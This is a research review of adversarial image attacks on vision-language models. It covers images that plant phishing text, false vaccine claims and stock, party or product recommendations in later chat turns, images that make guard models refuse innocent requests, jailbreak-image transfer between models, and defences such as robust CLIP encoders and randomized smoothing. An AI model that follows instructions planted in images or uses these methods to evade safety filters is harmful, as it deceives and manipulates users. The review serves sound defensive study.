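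OpenFlamingo can caption a picture without examples (zero-shot) or after seeing four captioned pictures (four-shot). Schlarmann and Hein chose two texts for the model to produce instead of a true caption. One was "Please reset your password", the kind of message that might start a fraud. The other was an eight-word claim that a person was suffering severe side effects after a vaccination. They used photographs of everyday scenes and counted an attempt as a success only if the output contained the exact text.

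| Planted text | Bound | Zero-shot | Four-shot, only the final picture altered | Four-shot, all five pictures altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password message | 1/255 | 51.66% | 53.2% | 86.0% |
| Password message | 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False health claim | 1/255 | 4.0% | 4.3% | 23.2% |
| False health claim | 4/255 | 83.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

Schlarmann and Hein attribute the lower rates for the health claim to its length. That is plausible, since each additional word is another chance for the output to go wrong. But the two texts also differ in subject, and two texts are too few to tell whether length or subject explains the lower rates.

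The four-shot results depend on who supplies the examples. An attacker who could alter all five pictures did far better at 1/255, but the person setting up the captioning tool would normally choose the four examples. When the attacker could alter only the final picture, the four clean examples gave no protection.

A third party may also want only to make the tool useless. In a second attack, Schlarmann and Hein tried only to make the correct caption unlikely. They scored the results with CIDEr, which compares a caption's phrases with those in captions that people wrote and gives more weight to unusual phrases. The model scored 84.0 on untouched photographs, 9.6 at 1/255 and 1.7 at 4/255. Randomly shuffling the human captions among the photographs gives about 3.0, so at the larger bound the model's captions scored worse than captions written for other pictures. At the smaller bound, the model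 described a herd of grazing horses as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket. The attack at 1/255 also reduced accuracy on a standard test of questions about pictures from 34.7 to 1.9 percent.

Schlarmann and Hein mention describing images for visually impaired people as one use for such models. A user who cannot see the image cannot notice even a large change to it, so attackers who target these users may have little need to limit how much they alter the image.

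### The cost of an invisible change

A tight bound on how much each pixel may change makes the search for an adversarial image longer. Schlarmann and Hein measured this on 100 photographs with a bound of 1/255. They searched separately for images that make the model output a text chosen by the attacker and for images that make it write an incorrect caption.

| Search steps | Planted text appears | CIDEr score when any wrong caption will do |
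|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 73.9 |
| 10 | 0% | 38.6 |
| 100 | 12% | 19.4 |
| 500 | 56% | 15.7 |
| 1,000 | 69% | 11.3 |
| 5,000 | 83% | 7.5 |

After ten steps the captions were already poor, but no planted text had appeared. Planting text is harder than causing errors because the exact text has to appear, while many different wrong captions count as errors.

The main experiments stopped the search at 500 steps because Schlarmann and Hein lacked the resources to run more. The 51.66 percent for the password message and the 4 percent for the health claim are therefore lower bounds on what image changes of one step can achieve. Schlarmann and Hein report that 5,000 search steps also improved the attack with the longer text, but they give only examples and no rate.

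With the looser bound of 4/255, 500 steps were enough to plant the password message every time. At 1/255, the attack still failed on 17 of the 100 photographs after 5,000 steps. The extra computation is substantial, but the attacker does it only once per picture, and the picture may reach thousands of people. The attacker can also see which pictures failed and not publish them.

These tests used the same fixed prompt to search for the image changes and to test them, so the model only captioned images, and no user typed anything. Bailey and colleagues' fixed-message images, which had to work whatever the user typed, failed on LLaVA until the bound reached 4/255. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a picture needs larger changes if it must work with many questions.

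### A planted image with no bound

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues had already described an attack on honest users in July 2023, in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. Earlier work on planted instructions had concerned models that fetch web pages or read email. Bagdasaryan and colleagues noticed that a model with no outside connection can also be attacked, because the user can unknowingly give it a manipulated image. For example, someone might ask a chatbot about a picture from a marketing email or a job applicant's photograph.

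Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked LLaVA and PandaGPT, a similar model that also accepts sound. In the simpler version of the attack, the model answers a request to describe the picture with text the attacker chose, such as a phishing message. In the other, which they call dialog poisoning, the model's first answer contains an instruction, for example to talk like a pirate. Because that answer stays in the conversation, the model keeps following the instruction in later replies. The model could still discuss what the picture showed. They present worked examples as proofs of concept and don't report success rates.

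Schlarmann and Hein object that this attack sets no limit on how much the image can change, so an honest user would notice the changes. Bagdasaryan and colleagues acknowledge that they set no limit and did not aim for stealth, although in several cases the change affected only an unimportant part of the picture and looked like a processing error. Dialog poisoning is also visible in the text, because the instruction appears in the model's first reply to the user.

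The objection matters less if users don't treat a visible flaw in a picture as a warning. People upload blurred, badly compressed and heavily filtered pictures all the time, and a strange patch in one corner may not stop them from asking about the rest. Neither study tested this on people. The objection doesn't apply when a program collects the picture and nobody looks at it, as with the browsing assistants Bailey and colleagues had in mind. The announced instruction seems the more serious weakness, because a user who gets an odd reply has reason to distrust the rest of the conversation.

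### Images that take effect later in a conversation

The 2023 attacks all targeted the model's first answer, which creates two problems for a third-party attacker. If the planted text appears whatever the user asks, the user becomes suspicious, and if it appears only after one particular question, the user has to ask that question straight after uploading the picture. Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, tried to solve both problems by relying on the picture normally staying in the model's input for the whole conversation, where it can affect a much later answer.

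In their scenario, the attacker posts an attractive picture on social media or a stock photo site. A user downloads it, asks a chatbot what it shows, gets a correct answer and moves on to other things. Much later the user raises the attacker's chosen topic and receives the planted recommendation. There were four:

- buy GameStop stock;
- vote for the "National Freedom Party";
- buy a Motorola Moto G56 phone;
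- buy an "Apple iCar", which does not exist.

Schlarmann and Hein paired the stock and party messages with 20 photographs of striking but little-known landmarks, which people might well ask a chatbot to identify. They paired the phone and car messages with 20 everyday photographs. They limited the changes to the images to 8/255, twice the larger bound of 2023, and call them imperceptible.

They attacked three open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, each with about eight billion parameters. The longest test conversations had 27 turns: a question about the picture, 25 unrelated questions and the question about the attacker's topic. More than 10,000 tokens could lie between the picture and the planted answer. The search had used conversations of at most eight turns.

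### Why an unknown conversation makes the task harder

A malicious user knows the whole input. They can optimise an image for one request, type exactly that request and try again if it fails. A third party who publishes an image can't influence the conversation after that. They don't know what the user will ask first, how many questions will come before the one that matters, or how the user will word it. They also can't predict the model's replies, which become part of the input for later answers and vary because the model samples its words at random.

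The image must also make the planted recommendation very likely after one kind of question while keeping it unlikely after all others. These goals conflict, and an image optimised only for the first tends to produce the recommendation too early.

Schlarmann and Hein tested their 2023 approach, with one prompt and one target text, against Qwen3-VL. It failed almost completely after the first turn, and it often put the recommendation into replies about other subjects. Results improved when the search also rewarded a normal answer to the first question, improved further when it covered whole conversations, and were best when those conversations varied in length. Searching for much longer brought no consistent gain and lowered success on a set of unfamiliar questions, which they interpret as overfitting to the conversations used in the search. In 2023, when the prompt never changed, more steps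 had always helped.

The researchers did not use most of the test questions in the search. One set of questions switched between topics such as email, snooker and heat pumps. Another was all about planning a holiday, which is closer to how people talk to a chatbot. The attack worked on both sets, and it succeeded only slightly less often when the researchers reworded the opening question and the question about the attacker's topic.

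### How often the planted recommendation appeared

An attempt counted as a success if the final answer included the planted name, with no refusal or competing brand, and no earlier reply had mentioned that name. Schlarmann and Hein plot the success rates turn by turn and describe them only as "substantial". Every combination of model and recommendation produced some successes. Qwen3-VL generally resisted the attack better than the older Qwen2.5-VL, and LLaVA-OneVision was usually the easiest to attack.

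Four people checked a sample of 56 replies, half final answers and half earlier ones. They agreed with the automatic test every time and rated 95.2 percent of the earlier replies as generally helpful. The sample came only from conversations that the test had counted as successes, so it indicates few false alarms but can't be used to estimate how many successes the test missed. Some near misses are strange, such as a conversation in which Qwen3-VL recommended an Apple iMac to a car buyer, then explained that the iMac is a desktop computer.

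Some of the earlier replies were also slightly odd. When asked how to organise an email inbox, one attacked model first said that the picture could not be used for this, then gave ordinary advice. A search for planted names doesn't detect such oddities, though an attentive user might.

The best source for percentages is a follow-up by another group. Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, attacked Qwen3-VL with the same photographs, recommendations and success test. They tested what happens when a system hides the picture from the model before the user raises the attacker's topic. Systems that handle long conversations may drop old inputs to save memory. The original attack never succeeded when the picture was hidden.

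Dobre and colleagues then optimised new images to keep working after the picture is removed. A language model stores intermediate results for each token to avoid recomputing them, and results computed while the picture was visible can still carry its influence. The new images produced the stock and party recommendations in roughly 80 to 90 percent of conversations, and the car and phone recommendations in 40 to 60 percent. Unaltered pictures almost never did, since the model normally declines to give such advice. These figures measure the modified attack and can't replace the missing figures for the original. They show that images within the same bound can often produce these recommendations in Qwen3-VL even after removal, which defeats the original images.

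Either the message or the picture could explain the difference between topics, because the stock and party messages always appeared with landmarks and the other two with everyday scenes.

Schlarmann and Hein argue that even moderate success rates are dangerous, because an attacker can test many pictures in advance and publish only those that work. One experiment by Dobre and colleagues gives an idea of how much this helps. They made three versions of each landmark picture and continued the conversations for 100 turns. On average, 42 percent of the versions still produced the stock recommendation. When they kept only the best version of each picture, the figure was 85 percent. They chose the best versions by their scores in the same conversations, which inflates the second figure, so an attacker would probably do somewhat worse with real users. Even so, the average over all images is a poor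 guide to the danger from the images an attacker would publish.

The effect can also persist after the conversation's earlier text is hidden. Dobre and colleagues had the model write a summary, then hid everything before it but kept the summary's stored results. The recommendation still appeared in 89 percent of conversations if the picture was still visible while the model wrote the summary, and in 70 percent if the picture had disappeared after the first answer. These rates again count the best of three versions. If the summary and every reply also had to be usable, the rates fell to 64 and 57 percent. In a separate test, rebuilding the stored results without the altered picture eliminated the effect.

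Some assistants save pictures in long-term memory and retrieve them in later sessions. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) tested altered pictures in five such memory systems, without using the models' weights. On average, 61.6 percent of the attacks steered the model towards visual content the attacker had chosen.

None of these rates measures harm to a user. The attacked models often backed up the recommendation with invented reasons. Qwen2.5-VL, which was released before the Moto G56, gave a long list of specifications for the phone, most of them false. Schlarmann and Hein expect such detail to make people more likely to believe the advice. They may be right, but Zhang and colleagues, who planted instructions in images in 2024, listed whether people find the resulting answers plausible and persuasive as an open question. A user who has just received a correct answer about a landmark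 may trust the chatbot about landmarks but still hesitate to buy a stock on its advice.

### Planted images that make safety filters reject innocent requests

A third party can also do damage without making a model write anything false. Many services screen each request with a guard model, a separate model that checks whether the request is safe before the main model receives it. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (August 2026), Shi, Yin and colleagues altered harmless pictures so that guard models would classify them as unsafe. An honest user who uploads such a picture with an ordinary request gets a refusal, and perhaps a warning about violent or sexual content.

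This attack makes sense only for a third party, since malicious users gain nothing from having their own requests refused. Shi and colleagues suggest the attacker could be a competitor who wants to drive customers away from a service. They also worry that frustrated users will switch the filter off, which would help malicious users.

They tested four guard models on everyday photographs paired with realistic requests, such as asking for an edit or a caption, that had not been used in the search. The guards rejected between 76 and 86 percent of these requests with a bound of 16/255, and between 70 and 81 percent with a bound of 8/255. They rejected at most 0.4 percent when the photographs were unaltered, partly because the researchers had removed pictures and requests that set off a guard without any attack. The researchers also tried to make Llama Guard 3 Vision, a guard model from Meta,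 assign the harmless picture to a category they had picked, such as violent crime, and succeeded in about 80 percent of cases.

Shi and colleagues also measured how much less often an attack succeeds when the attacker doesn't know the user's words. An earlier method, which optimises an image for a fixed list of requests, made Llama Guard reject 96.5 percent of the requests on that list but only 68.7 percent of new ones. Their own method aims to make the image look unsafe to Llama Guard whatever text comes with it. Its success rate fell less, from 98.9 to 82.8 percent, and was 75 percent when the image came with no text. A third party who doesn't know the user's request can therefore avoid much of the drop, though not all of it.

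Shi and colleagues describe their changes as imperceptible even at 16/255, their default bound. In 2023, Schlarmann and Hein had called 16/255 a large bound and associated it with malicious users. Shi and colleagues support their claim with example pictures and LPIPS, a computed measure of how different two pictures look, where zero means no difference. The scores were 0.21 at 8/255 and 0.31 at 16/255. They consider these low, but without human judgements it is hard to know whether someone glancing at a photograph would notice the changes. Mia and Amini measured structural similarity and found considerable damage at 16/255. The results at 8/255 are therefore safer to rely on for an attack that must escape notice, and they are only a few points lower.

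Processing images before they reached the guard weakened the attack but did not stop it. At 8/255, standard JPEG compression reduced success against Llama Guard from 78.4 to 71.2 percent, and the most effective smoothing filter reduced it to 61.4 percent. Switching to a different guard model reduced success far more. Images made for one of the four guards caused false rejections in at most 3.7 percent of cases on the other three. Shi and colleagues count this as an advantage for an attacker who runs a competing service, because the attacker's own filter would keep working. But the attacker must also know which guard the target service uses and have its weights.

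## Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024: whether the images work on models they were not made for

In the 2023 experiments, the attacker could download the target model's weights. Most users of closed models can't, so the threat to those models depends on transfer, meaning whether images optimised on open models also work on closed ones. If the images transfer well, anyone who can run a small open model can attack the largest commercial services, but if they rarely transfer, the attack is mostly limited to models with public weights.

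Schaeffer and colleagues tested jailbreak images on more than 40 open models and found that the images almost never worked on a model they were not made for. Two earlier results had suggested that they would. Adversarial images made for one classifier often fool others, and the text attack that Zou and colleagues optimised on open models also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

### A rise in toxicity and a message that never appeared

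Qi and colleagues had already tried their images on other models. The table gives the share of continuations that Perspective rated as toxic.

| Image made for | Tested on MiniGPT-4 | Tested on InstructBLIP | Tested on LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8% | 34.2% | 9.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2% | 57.5% | 17.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4% | 61.3% | 20.6% |
| LLaVA | 44.8% | 46.5% | 52.3% |

The effect carried over best between similar models. On InstructBLIP, the image made for MiniGPT-4 produced 86 percent of the rise that InstructBLIP's own image did. Both models use Vicuna and the same type of image encoder. On LLaVA, which has a different encoder and a better-aligned language model, the images made for the other two models produced only a fifth and a quarter of the rise.

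These figures make the attack look somewhat more effective than it is, because the table shows only the best result on each target from the four images made for each model. For example, the unbounded image made for LLaVA did not raise MiniGPT-4's toxicity at all. An attacker who can query the target could also pick the best image, but only after trying all four.

More toxic text is also a weaker result than compliance with harmful requests. The test prompts only ask the model to continue in the same tone, so often there is no refusal to overcome. If someone asks for a fake news story, the model has to agree and then write something that serves the purpose. An image that makes a model a little ruder could raise the toxicity score without changing how the model treats such requests. Qi and colleagues did not run their hand-judged test on transferred images, so their results don't show whether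 compliance transferred too. Even with the more effective of the two transferred images, about four in five of LLaVA's continuations were not toxic.

Bailey and colleagues used a much stricter test, in which the model had to produce the attacker's fixed message word for word. Images made for either of two open models, LLaVA and BLIP-2, never passed this test on the other. The researchers then optimised one image on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together. It worked 99.8 percent of the time on LLaVA and 80.6 percent on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2.

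The image affected BLIP-2 slightly. During the search, the loss on BLIP-2 fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If this is an average per token, as is usual, the typical probability of each token in the message rose from under 1 percent to between 2 and 5 percent, which is still far too low for the model to produce a whole sentence correctly. Qi and colleagues' test could detect such a slight influence, but Bailey and colleagues' test could detect only complete control.

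### More than forty models, and almost no transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues measured whether an answer was both harmful and useful to the person asking. Claude 3 Opus rated each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and helpful), and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 100 percent. A score of 50 percent therefore means an average rating of 3, not that half the requests succeeded. The researchers had also tried two specialised classifiers, but dropped them because their results often differed from the researchers' own judgments.

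Most of the models came from Prismatic, a collection of vision-language models that differ in known ways, such as the image encoder, the language model or the training data. The researchers added 18 new ones built on more recent language models, including Llama 3 and Gemma. None of the Prismatic models had safety training after its developers attached the image encoder, so when an image fails on them, strong refusals are probably not the reason.

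The search was much like the one Bailey and colleagues used for their unbounded jailbreak. To attack several models at once, Schaeffer and colleagues added the models' losses together. They tried three sets of target answers (formulaic agreements, answers adapted from human conversations, and 48,000 generated examples on 51 topics) and started each search from either noise or a photograph.

Schaeffer and colleagues first attacked 30 models one at a time. Every image worked on the model it was made for, usually within 500 steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. None worked on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model. The starting picture and the choice of target answers made no difference.

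Schaeffer and colleagues made three images, each by attacking a different group of eight models at once. Each image worked on all eight models in its group, even with requests that the search had not used, but on no model outside the group. Attacking several models at once should have helped, because an image that works on all of them seems less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. Continuing the search for much longer did not make the images work on other models either. Surprisingly, attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

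"No transfer" here means no detectable rise in scores. Schaeffer and colleagues report that scores fluctuated by about 10 points in either direction without any attack, because the models sample their words at random. They could have missed a rise as small as the 8.7 points by which one of Qi and colleagues' images raised LLaVA's toxicity, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

### The exceptions were close relatives

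Because the images did not transfer between unrelated models, the researchers tested closely related ones, where transfer should be easiest. Four models started out identical, with the same encoder, language model and initial values in the connector, the small network that converts image features into vectors for the language model. One was trained on a standard set of image instructions and the other three on the same set plus extra data. An image made for the first model raised the scores of the other three from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with about 87.5 percent on the first model.

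The image also had less effect the more the model was trained on the same data. The researchers attacked a model that had gone through its training data once, then tried the image on later versions. After three passes through the data, the score was about 40 percent, against roughly 30 percent without an attack.

A small change in the training procedure stopped transfer entirely. Some developers train the connector alone before training it together with the language model, while others train both together from the start. An image made for a model trained in one stage had no effect on a model that started from the same parts but was trained in two.

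Images transferred much better when Schaeffer and colleagues optimised them on groups of models closely related to the target. They used one, two or eight models that differed from the target in a single detail of training. Transfer improved each time the group grew, and with eight models the scores came close to the maximum. The two-stage model again resisted the attack, even when they used all eight.

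An attacker who targets a large commercial model has no closely related model to work with. A company that lightly retrains an open model and keeps the result private is more exposed, because the attacker can download the original. But the results on later versions suggest that an image may lose most of its effect if the company retrains the model for long enough.

### Why an image might fit only one model

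Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the search may have too many possible images to choose from. A 20-token text attack has roughly 10^100 possible texts, whereas their 512 × 512 pixel images allow about 10^1,900,000 possibilities. With so many candidates, the search can always find an image that works on the models under attack without relying on anything those models share with others. This would also explain why eight models were no harder to attack than one.

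If so, adding a bound alone might not solve the problem, because it would remove little of this freedom. With a limit of 8/255 around a mid-grey picture of that size, about 10^968,000 images would still be possible. To help transfer, a restriction would probably have to exclude patterns that only one model responds to, rather than large changes as such.

The failure on the two-stage model suggests another cause, since the two training procedures differ in how they prepare the connector. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, which distinguishes attacks on data that all models read in the same way from attacks on a model's internal representations, which each model may arrange differently.

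A small example shows why the arrangement matters. Suppose a model computes two internal numbers, a and b, stores them in that order, and outputs a. A second model stores the same numbers in the opposite order and outputs the second one, which is also a. The two models give the same output for every input, so any change to the input affects both outputs equally. But if an attacker adds 5 to the stored number in first place, the first model's output rises by 5 and the second model's output doesn't change.

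Gupta and colleagues prove a general version of this. They take two models that behave identically but whose internal representations differ by a random rotation, and apply the best internal attack on the first model to the second. The attack is as likely to push the second model's output in the wrong direction as in the right one. Its effect on the second model is typically about 1/√H times as large as on the first, where H is the number of internal values. For H = 4,096, that is under 2 percent.

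Gupta and colleagues argue that images belong with the internal attacks because the connector was added late and differs so much between models that an image acts on the language model like a direct change to its internal values. This isn't obvious, because every model receives the same pixels, just as every model receives the same words, and attacks on pixels also transferred between the image classifiers in their own experiments.

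Some of their experiments support this. They compared how the models represent the same ordinary pictures and found no two models with similar vectors just after the connector, although models that shared a language model had similar ones again by the last layer. They then skipped the connector and optimised the vectors that the language model receives, and these did transfer to other models. The search over these vectors also had an enormous number of possibilities, so a large search space alone cannot prevent transfer. This is little help to someone attacking a closed service, who can submit an image but not the vectors.

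Text attacks on the Prismatic models did transfer. Gupta and colleagues optimised a text on two models at a time and tested it on 14 others, where success ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The models therefore share some weaknesses. This doesn't settle which explanation is right, because a short text both avoids the connector and gives the search far less freedom than an image does.

The connector also can't explain every failure. Rando and colleagues found no transfer between versions of Chameleon, which has no connector of this kind and converts each picture into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. That conversion blocks gradients, so the researchers replaced it with a smooth approximation during the search. With one type of approximation, their images succeeded on 70 percent of requests while the approximation was in place, but on none when the same model processed them normally. With another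 type, success fell from 71.3 to 47.5 percent. An image can evidently fit one way of processing pictures so closely that it fails when the same model processes it slightly differently. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the Chameleon models also represent images differently from one another, but they did not test this.

### Failing to find an attack is not proof that none exists

Schaeffer and colleagues write in bold type, "we do not claim that transfer attacks against VLMs do not exist". They lacked the computing power to try more elaborate methods and say that a different search might have changed their findings. Their caution is well founded, because text attacks also looked weak in June 2023, a month before a better search succeeded against the same kind of model.

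Schaeffer and colleagues doubted an earlier report, by Niu and colleagues in 2024, that images optimised on three versions of MiniGPT-4 also jailbroke other open models. Niu and colleagues had only checked the responses for refusal phrases, and they gave no success rates without the attack. Their success rate of about 25 percent for LLaVA was close to what Schaeffer and colleagues measured on their own models with no attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA the prompt from one of the published examples without any image, it wrote almost the same fake news story as in the example. A claim of transfer therefore needs a comparison with the same prompt and no adversarial image.

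### Newer images that do bring compliance

Better evidence of transfer came two years later. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) made one image on the open model Qwen2-VL and tested it on five other open models. A model judged whether each answer satisfied the harmful request. On AdvBench, the success rate averaged 52 percent, against 6 percent without an attack. On a milder set of requests, the rate was 39 percent for GPT-4.1-nano (26 percent without an attack), 42 percent for Gemini-2.5-flash-lite (28 percent) and 16 percent for Claude-3-haiku (6 percent).

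The attack also rewords the request, so some of the gain may come from the new wording. On AdvBench, the new wording alone succeeded 91 percent of the time on a recent version of LLaVA, and the image added only two points. But the image raised success from 10 to 72 percent on Qwen-VL-Chat, and from 2 to 30 percent on GLM-4.1V, which belongs to an unrelated family of models. These two results are good evidence that an image can make an open model comply even if it was made for a different one. They also suggest that transfer failed in 2024 partly because the search did not find images that would work on other models.

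Cui and colleagues' other comparisons fit the idea that too much freedom in changing the image hurts transfer. When they removed their restrictions on the image, the success rate rose from 82 to 90 percent on the model it was made for, but the average on four other models fell from 72 to 52 percent. So someone without the target model's weights can get a worse image from a less restricted search.

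The evidence on commercial models is much weaker. Cui and colleagues give no figures for the new wording alone on these models, so the image's share of the gain is unknown. Judging by the percentages, they also tested only about 50 requests per model. By the two-standard-error rule, none of the three gains is clearly more than chance, although the pooled gain of 12 points just exceeds its margin of 10. All three models were the smallest of their generation, and in tests on open models the attack worked less well on larger ones.

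### Making a model misdescribe a picture

Attacks with a different aim succeed much more often on commercial models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures so that models would describe something else, such as a market scene that wasn't there. With a bound of 16/255, the attack succeeded 77.1 percent of the time across ten commercial models, including GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. An attack counted as successful if a model judge found the target model's description of the altered picture similar enough to its description of the picture the attacker had chosen. With a bound of 8/255, the average success rate on six of the models was 47.7 percent. More reasoning before the answer did not reliably protect the models, and on GPT-5.5 it raised the attack's success rate from 64 to 70 percent.

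These results are weak evidence about toxic text. The model answers an ordinary question and breaks no rule, so the attack has no refusal to overcome. Bailey and colleagues made the same distinction when they compared their work with earlier attacks that had transferred to closed models. The earlier attacks changed what a picture seemed to contain, while their own hid instructions in it. The first kind probably transfers better because all these models have to learn what a market looks like from similar pictures. There is no comparable reason for the same pattern of pixels to make them all abandon a refusal.

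Making a model misdescribe a picture can still defeat a safety check that relies on the model looking at it. Nie and colleagues asked models whether images contained unsafe material such as violence or sexual content. GPT-5.5 caught 76.3 percent of the unsafe images before the attack and 9.1 percent after it, and Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.7 to 1.0 percent. This would help someone publish forbidden pictures, but it wouldn't help them get a model to write abuse. Some attacks on a model's perception also don't transfer to other models. Shi and colleagues' altered photographs rarely fooled any guard model except the one they were made for.

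## Defences when the change to the image has no limit

Developers can defend a model against adversarial images by training it on attacked pictures, cleaning each picture before the model receives it, changing how the model works internally, or checking the answer before the user sees it. Most defences that deal with the picture itself come from research on classifiers and assume a small change to an ordinary photograph. A malicious user doesn't have to keep the change small or start from an ordinary photograph, so these defences may fail even if they did well in published tests.

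### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training is the method that Mądry and colleagues used to make classifiers more robust. During training, the developer attacks each picture x and teaches the model to give the correct output y anyway:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

Here θ is the weights of the model f, L is the loss and δ is the change to the image. The inner search finds the most damaging change within the bound, and the outer search adjusts the weights so that the model withstands it.

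In 2023, Qi and colleagues gave three reasons to doubt that this would stop jailbreak images. It needed too much computation for models as large as language models, most such defences assumed a fixed set of labels, and the small bound no longer applied once the attacker could make visible changes. Later researchers have partly overcome the first two problems, mainly by working on the image encoder, which is much smaller than the language model, but the third remains.

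The training covers a tiny region around each photograph. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a bound of 4/255 allows changes that move a 224 × 224 pixel picture a straight-line distance of at most about 6. A picture of random noise typically lies at least 112 from any photograph chosen in advance. If the model resists an adversarial image that looks like noise, that is because its training happened to generalise that far.

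Defences have improved slowly even against attacks that can change the image only slightly. Bailey and colleagues point out that, with a bound of 8/255, the best accuracy under attack on one standard set of tiny photographs rose only from 65.88 percent in October 2020 to 70.69 percent in August 2023.

### What a certificate guarantees

Adversarial training does not prove that a model is robust, since a better search may find a change that the training missed. A certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the result. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) states this size as a radius R, where the classifier gives the same label to every image whose distance from the image x is at most R.

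Computing R exactly can be intractable for large networks, so researchers use randomized smoothing. The system makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common result. If there are two possible results and the more common one has probability p under this noise, the certified radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. Suppose σ is half the brightness range, which obscures most of the picture, and the model's answer is harmless on 90 percent of the noisy copies. Then R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a change of this size moves each colour value by about 0.4 of a step on the 0 to 255 scale. Raising p to 99.9 percent increases this to about one step.

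Because a vision-language model writes free text instead of choosing a label, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a second language model to sort the answers, in the simplest case into harmful and harmless. The method still gives a valid radius if this judge makes mistakes, as long as its error rate is below one half. A judge may not meet this condition. Eiras and colleagues found one that missed half of the unsafe answers they gave it. The method also takes a lot of computation, since each certificate requires many complete answers and judgements.

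This kind of guarantee is useful against a third-party attack. If the certified radius around a planted picture is larger than the attacker's change, the model's answer falls in the same class as its answer to the original photograph. A malicious user's noise image has no original. The system can still compute a radius around it, but if the model writes abuse for most noisy copies of the image, the certificate only proves that nearby images have the same result.

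A guarantee that covered every possible image would make sense for harmful text, though not for labels, and a model that refused every request would satisfy it. But smoothing cannot give a useful model that guarantee. The distance from an all-black picture to an all-white one is 388. To certify that radius with p at 99.9 percent, the noise would need a standard deviation about 125 times the brightness range, which would destroy the picture.

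### Robust CLIP and jailbreak images

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, trained only the image encoder. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the same version of CLIP, so one robust replacement could protect both without any further training. The method, FARE, starts from the original encoder and adjusts a copy, φ, to make this quantity small for each photograph x:

max ‖φ(z) − φ_original(x)‖² over all z within ε of x

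The features of even the worst altered version of a photograph should match the features the original encoder computed for the clean one. Training took two passes through a standard photograph collection and about 0.2 percent of the computation used to train CLIP.

FARE worked well against the planted messages it was meant to stop. With LLaVA's ordinary encoder, an attacker limited to changes of 4/255 could make the model output a chosen message every time. With a FARE encoder trained at that bound, none of 150 attempts succeeded, even with 10,000 search steps. However, on unaltered images, FARE lowered LLaVA's captioning score from 115.5 to 102.4 and its accuracy on questions about text in images from 37.1 to 27.6 percent.

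Schlarmann and colleagues also ran Qi and colleagues' toxicity attack on LLaVA, making new images for each encoder. They then gave the model 40 harmful instructions with each image, and the table shows how many succeeded. TeCoA is an earlier method that trains the encoder to keep assigning the right label to altered photographs.

| Bound | Ordinary CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 14 | 13 |
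| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

Up to 32/255, eight times the bound used in training, the attack made little difference to the robust encoders. At 64/255 it added nine successes with TeCoA and ten with FARE. The robust encoders still helped at that level, but harmful answers clearly increased. The test stopped at 64/255, and a malicious user could go further. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and say it "might overestimate robustness", since better attacks may appear.

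### Stronger encoders in 2025 and 2026

FARE adapts an existing encoder with little computation. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained an encoder from scratch on attacked pictures, using web images and captions, and then trained LLaVA on attacked pictures too. They estimate that adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training. Training the encoder took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips, and training LLaVA took a day and a half on 32 graphics processors.

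The extra training let the model withstand larger changes. When changes were limited to 16/255, planted messages appeared in 65 percent of attempts with FARE and in 3.3 percent (2 of 60) with Wang and colleagues' most robust model. That model scored about seven points lower than ordinary LLaVA on two tests of questions about pictures, one of which concerned writing. Without the second stage, it lost at most one point on these tests.

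At 16/255, attack images made for the most robust models also seemed to contain parts of the target message as visible writing. An honest user might notice the writing, which helps against planted images. A malicious user would not mind it, but readable text is at least closer to the typed requests that developers train models to refuse.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested jailbreak images with a bound of 128/255, the loosest in these studies. They built versions of LLaVA on a public encoder that other researchers had trained on attacked web images and captions. Then they repeated Qi and colleagues' attack and used Detoxify to count toxic continuations of about 1,200 prompts.

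| Image encoder | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP (similar to FARE) | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| Encoder trained on attacked web images | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| The same, with LLaVA also trained on attacked pictures | 196 | 252 | 261 |

FARE halved the number of toxic outputs at 16/255, but at 128/255 the model produced more of them with FARE than with no defence. The results at smaller bounds did not predict this. The encoder trained on web images did much better, with almost no increase in toxic outputs between 64/255 and 128/255, even though its training used far smaller changes.

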